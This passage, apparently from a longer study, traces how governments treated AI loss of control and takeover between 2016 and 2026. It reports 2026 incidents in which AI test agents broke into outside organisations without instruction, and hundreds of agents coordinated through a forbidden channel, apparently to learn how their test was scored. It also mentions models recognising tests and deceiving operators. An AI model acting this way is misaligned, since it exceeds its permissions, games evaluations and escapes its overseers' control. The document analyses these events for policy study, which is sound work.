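Most academic work still treats AI as something states use against one another. According to Rendall and colleagues, international relations scholars have focused "overwhelmingly" on narrow AI, which works only within a particular field. A typical example, James Johnson's *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare* (2024), describes how AI-enabled weapons might turn a limited clash between the United States and China over Taiwan into an unintended nuclear exchange. In his account, people lose control of events because fighting becomes too fast and complex, not because the machines have aims of their own.

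Johnson presents invented scenarios as an alternative to statistics and historical comparison, and uses them to test strategists' assumptions. Fiction has thus become an acceptable method in a security journal when, as in Chesney's time, it depicts named states fighting a war that planners already expect.

The footnotes of *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* give a rough idea of where each kind of work appears. On nuclear command, military decisions and the balance of power, Rendall and colleagues often cite strategic journals such as *Survival* and the *Texas National Security Review*. On conflict between people and AI, they rely mainly on philosophers, the journals *AI & Society* and *Foresight*, and websites. One exception is a 2016 article by Kareem Ayoub and Payne in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, which they cite on the possibility that people and machines might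 each have a reason to strike first. The pattern is suggestive at best, because they chose these references to support an argument and no count of the security journals' articles for 2026 is available.

Think tanks have gone further than the journals. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) applied "indications and warning" to AI. Intelligence agencies developed this method to detect an enemy preparing to attack. Analysts decide in advance which signs to look for, then watch for them. The institute's list of signs includes AI systems deceiving their operators, and its report has a section on signs that observers had already seen.

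## Governments and loss of control, 2016 to 2026

In June 2016 the Obama White House asked the public for advice on artificial intelligence. Some of the 161 replies came from researchers who worried about machines more capable than people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that studies how people could control such machines, presents these concerns alongside the government's response in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). The government published its response that October in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The subcommittee that prepared it included representatives of the Defense Department, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

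### Two governments on science fiction

The council gave machine takeover less than a page. It described an intelligence explosion that might leave people "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". It remarked that science fiction had long dealt with the subject and concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

The council defended this dismissal by arguing that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not the fears were justified. Those policies were to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems and to pay for research on later ones. The argument holds for measures that help in both cases, such as better computer security. It is weaker for measures that take years to prepare and matter mainly if the fears are justified, such as a treaty, an inspection system or a plan for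 shutting down a machine that resists.

The council also relied on its expectation that general AI would not arrive for at least several decades. It recalled Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction that a computer would beat people at chess within ten years, when in fact it took forty. Bill Hibbard, who had published a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, complained in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* that the report's low estimate of AI's impact had led to weak recommendations on openness.

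British ministers reached a different conclusion five years later, in the *National AI Strategy* of September 2021. They conceded that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "may seem like a science fiction concept" and that it had seemed about twenty years away since the 1950s, but they promised to take seriously the long-term risk of AGI with the wrong goals. They told the Office for AI to coordinate an assessment of that risk across government. Central government was also to work with the security services to consider AI, both narrow and general, "as a top-level security issue".

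The strategy notes the danger but does not explain how a machine might escape control or what ministers would do about it. It did make somebody responsible for the question, whereas the American officers who laughed at the subject in 2022 had no such office to refer it to.

### From "issues of control" to a definition

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that made companies report on powerful AI models that might threaten national security. One of the threats he listed was a model that permitted "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation", which is close to Bostrom's treacherous turn. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

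Two days after Biden signed it, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had broken codes. The governments, including those of the United States and China, agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. They warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Like the British strategy, the declaration mentions the problem but goes no further. A commentator on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, gave the wording "maybe B+" and noted that it did not mention AI takeover. The vague wording probably made agreement easier, because a government could sign without accepting any particular account of how machines would take control.

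The US State Department paid for a much blunter report, *Defense in Depth*, which Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) wrote for the company Gladstone AI after thirteen months of work and conversations with more than 200 people. They named two dangers of advanced AI, weaponization and loss of control, and compared them to weapons of mass destruction. They defined loss of control as a failure in which a system becomes "so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". Their plan included a licensing agency, limits on the supply of advanced chips, an international inspectorate and warning signs for officials to watch.

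Harris and colleagues analysed the danger in terms strategists would recognise, measuring safety by "breakout" time, a term from nuclear arms control. They defined it as the time a newcomer would need to train a system as good as the best existing one, and gave the example of a regime that kept this above 18 months for a model equal to GPT-4. This measures how quickly a rival or a terrorist could catch up, but not whether the leading company could still control its own system. They had no separate measure for loss of control, the one danger that was new to security officials.

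According to ABC 17 News, Gladstone asked experts at the leading AI companies for their private estimates of the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. The estimates ranged from 4 to 20 per cent, and Gladstone warned that they were informal and probably biased. No such incident happened, but that is weak evidence against the estimates, since even a 20 per cent risk means an 80 per cent chance of no incident.

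The document was not American policy, and its opening page states that the views are the authors' own. TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024) reported that the department had paid $250,000 for it. David Bader, the expert in the title, saw "a lot of hype" in the document along with many real threats.

The fullest government-backed analysis is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and more than a hundred other experts released in February 2026. It continues a series that grew out of the Bletchley meeting. The experts use "loss of control" for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. They judged that existing systems could not yet cause this but were improving at relevant tasks, such as working alone for long periods. They also reported that models had become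 more likely to recognise when they were being tested. The experts disagreed about how likely loss of control was.

### What defence ministries wrote

Defence ministries had used "loss of control" in a different sense. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, which Scharre's team prepared, told designers to guard against "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The concern was enemy hackers, as it had been for the officials who watched *WarGames*.

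NATO came closer to addressing loss of control in October 2021, when its members adopted six principles for military AI. Under one of these, governability, they undertook to build systems whose operators could detect unintended behaviour and disengage or deactivate the system. This remedy for machines that act against their owners' wishes depends on the switch working and on somebody knowing when to use it, which Wiener had doubted in 1960. British defence ministers promised in 2022 that people would keep political control of nuclear weapons at all times, whatever part AI played in the country's strategic systems. Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

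All these promises concern delegation to machines. Documents that rank threats were slower to cover machines that take control for themselves. The British government's National Risk Register of 2023 listed AI among its long-running risks, but its examples were disinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness. The Strategic Defence Review of 2025 treated AI largely as a means of making British forces faster and more lethal. It called for a "digital targeting web" by 2027 to link sensors with weapons. Adams thought this kind of project would leave people unable to follow their own battles.

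The US Congress went further in the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025. Section 1535 requires the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee under the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must study which technologies might lead to AGI, follow rivals' progress towards it, and propose a policy for adopting and overseeing such systems. Its report is due by 31 January 2027. Senior defence officials had not had this duty before, though the section treats AGI as something the armed forces may want to acquire as well as a source of risk.

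The plainest official statement about AI takeover came from China. In September 2024 a national committee on cybersecurity standards published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists the risk of future AI gathering resources, copying itself and "attempting to seize control from humans". The committee too noted the danger without analysing it, in one sentence of a long list of more ordinary risks. A second version, in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. Both are civilian documents, so they do not show what Chinese generals think.

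### The break-ins of 2026

Until July 2026, officials who discussed loss of control had to rely on arguments and laboratory tests. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Nobody had told them to. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026, OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

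OpenAI, the evaluation group METR and the research group Redwood each published an investigation on 26 August. METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR judged that the main purpose was to find out how the test was being scored, much as Wiener's imaginary war machine had played for points.

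This was not a takeover by the definition used here. The agents gained no authority over anyone, and OpenAI moved to contain them once it knew. But it was more than an ordinary malfunction, because the agents worked together towards a goal OpenAI had not chosen, and OpenAI, though it had the power to stop them, did not find out until a week after the attack had finished.

On 30 July Anthropic announced that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during faulty security tests going back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. By 9 September the company had disclosed a fourth case. In late September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI agents had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models and shelved a planned release.

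Some of the most useful evidence came from a government body, the UK's AI Security Institute. On 28 September, according to The Next Web, it reported that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had attacked targets outside its assigned task in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model. The institute had switched off the protections that OpenAI adds against hacking, so the figures show how the model tended to behave without them and do not measure how often it would do this in ordinary use.

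In these cases, the companies were testing systems for their ability to break into computers, and faults in some of the tests gave the systems access to real targets. A less alarming reading is that the systems were doing what they were being tested on, not rebelling. This explanation fits Anthropic's account of its own tests best. It fits the Hugging Face attack less well, because hundreds of agents cooperated through a channel they were not supposed to have.

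The American authorities that reacted were mostly those that deal with companies. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach. On 30 September an official of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating several AI companies. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI admitted its part in the July attack, so the attack cannot have been its original reason.

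### The Security Council, the accord and the task force

On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council, and the Associated Press reported that they described AI as a possible risk to everyone. The council had first discussed AI in July 2023, when Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned its members about human extinction. Unlike Zeng, Altman and Amodei had recently had to explain break-ins by their own companies' systems.

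Six days later Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

On 4 October Trump appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) describes Clayton as a Wall Street lawyer with no background in technology, and links the appointment to warnings researchers gave after AI systems hacked outside organisations. The force's other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel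 office. They have 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so their report is due at the start of February 2027, within days of the Pentagon committee's deadline.

The force's instructions deal more with incidents than with machines that have their own aims. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that the force will review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other failures, and how the government could respond better, including with its existing powers. Its charter also warns against regulation that would stifle innovation, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Clayton had rejected a pause in AI development a few days before his appointment. He promised to promote the technology and its safety together, as the country had done with aviation.

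The accord provides less than the comparison with aviation implies. American airliners are safe partly because a public agency has to certify them and can ground them, but the companies that signed the accord don't need anyone's permission to release a model.

### Washington and Beijing

On 25 September, at the end of a summit between the United States and China in Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "Super Intelligence" and a channel for the two countries to tell each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the American and Chinese statements side by side. They are almost identical, except that the Chinese one refers throughout to "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed on the new term "Super Intelligence".

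Bostrom used "superintelligence" for an intellect far beyond any human one, but Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for all AI because he dislikes the word "artificial". An American official who uses the term in 2026 may therefore mean a machine that could outwit humanity or an ordinary chatbot, which matters for anyone searching official documents for signs of concern.

The incident channel resembles the 1963 direct line between Washington and Moscow. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) pointed out in *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, that the summit had produced no formal agreement on AI, and argued that the two governments needed to get into the habit of talking before a crisis. Such a channel would clearly have been useful in July if the agents had broken into a Chinese company and Beijing had suspected an American attack.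 It would have helped little in the first week, because the agents' owner did not know what they had done.

In November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, gave the dialogue a wider purpose. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that he hoped the two countries would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

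Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which cites Reuters. If his account is accurate, the promise goes well beyond the one Xi and Biden made about nuclear weapons in 2024. But Bessent did not explain what makes an operation major or what a person has to do to be involved. An officer who approves a plan he has no time to read is involved in it, though Zweibelson would place him behind the loop.

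Xi's request was broader because it was not limited to military uses. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that he asked both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Trump did not go that far, and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he used the same gathering to oppose global regulation of AI. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

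### A security problem or a race

One reading of these events is that governments now treat machine takeover as a security problem. In 2016 American officials regarded it as science fiction. Ten years later, the director of national intelligence leads a task force on AI, senior Pentagon officials are legally required to study AGI, and two rival nuclear powers have promised to warn each other about AI incidents. Xi has also spoken at a summit meeting about keeping AI under human control.

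On the other reading, officials are using new terms for two older concerns, cybersecurity and competition with China. The incidents were break-ins, and the Super Intelligence Force is to review how agencies report break-ins. When Clayton called super intelligence "a national security issue", he was explaining why America should not fall behind. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* quotes him as saying that "the risk of not being first is high". Bessent told his interviewer that American companies' technological lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

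Trump's refusal to slow development supports the second reading, because a president who thought machines might soon escape human control would probably welcome a delay. In late September, after OpenAI had paused its own training, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI.

Trump could be concerned and still have refused because of rivalry, as in Vinge's argument of 1993. But that argument applies to a country that stops alone, so it gives no reason to reject limits that bind both sides. Yet according to Cybernews, Trump said on 29 September, four days after the dialogue was announced, that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI. He may doubt that anyone could check whether China was keeping to such limits, which is a serious objection. Even so, the most he has accepted is a rule about who launches a military operation.

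The second reading fits the White House better, while the first better fits some of the bodies below it. The British institute measures how often a model exceeds its instructions, and the Pentagon committee has to consider systems that do not yet exist, but both are small parts of their governments. The older attitude also survives outside government. Less than three months after the attack on Hugging Face, Townhall's report on Clayton's appointment attributed claims about imminent rogue-AI attacks largely to "science-fiction anxieties".
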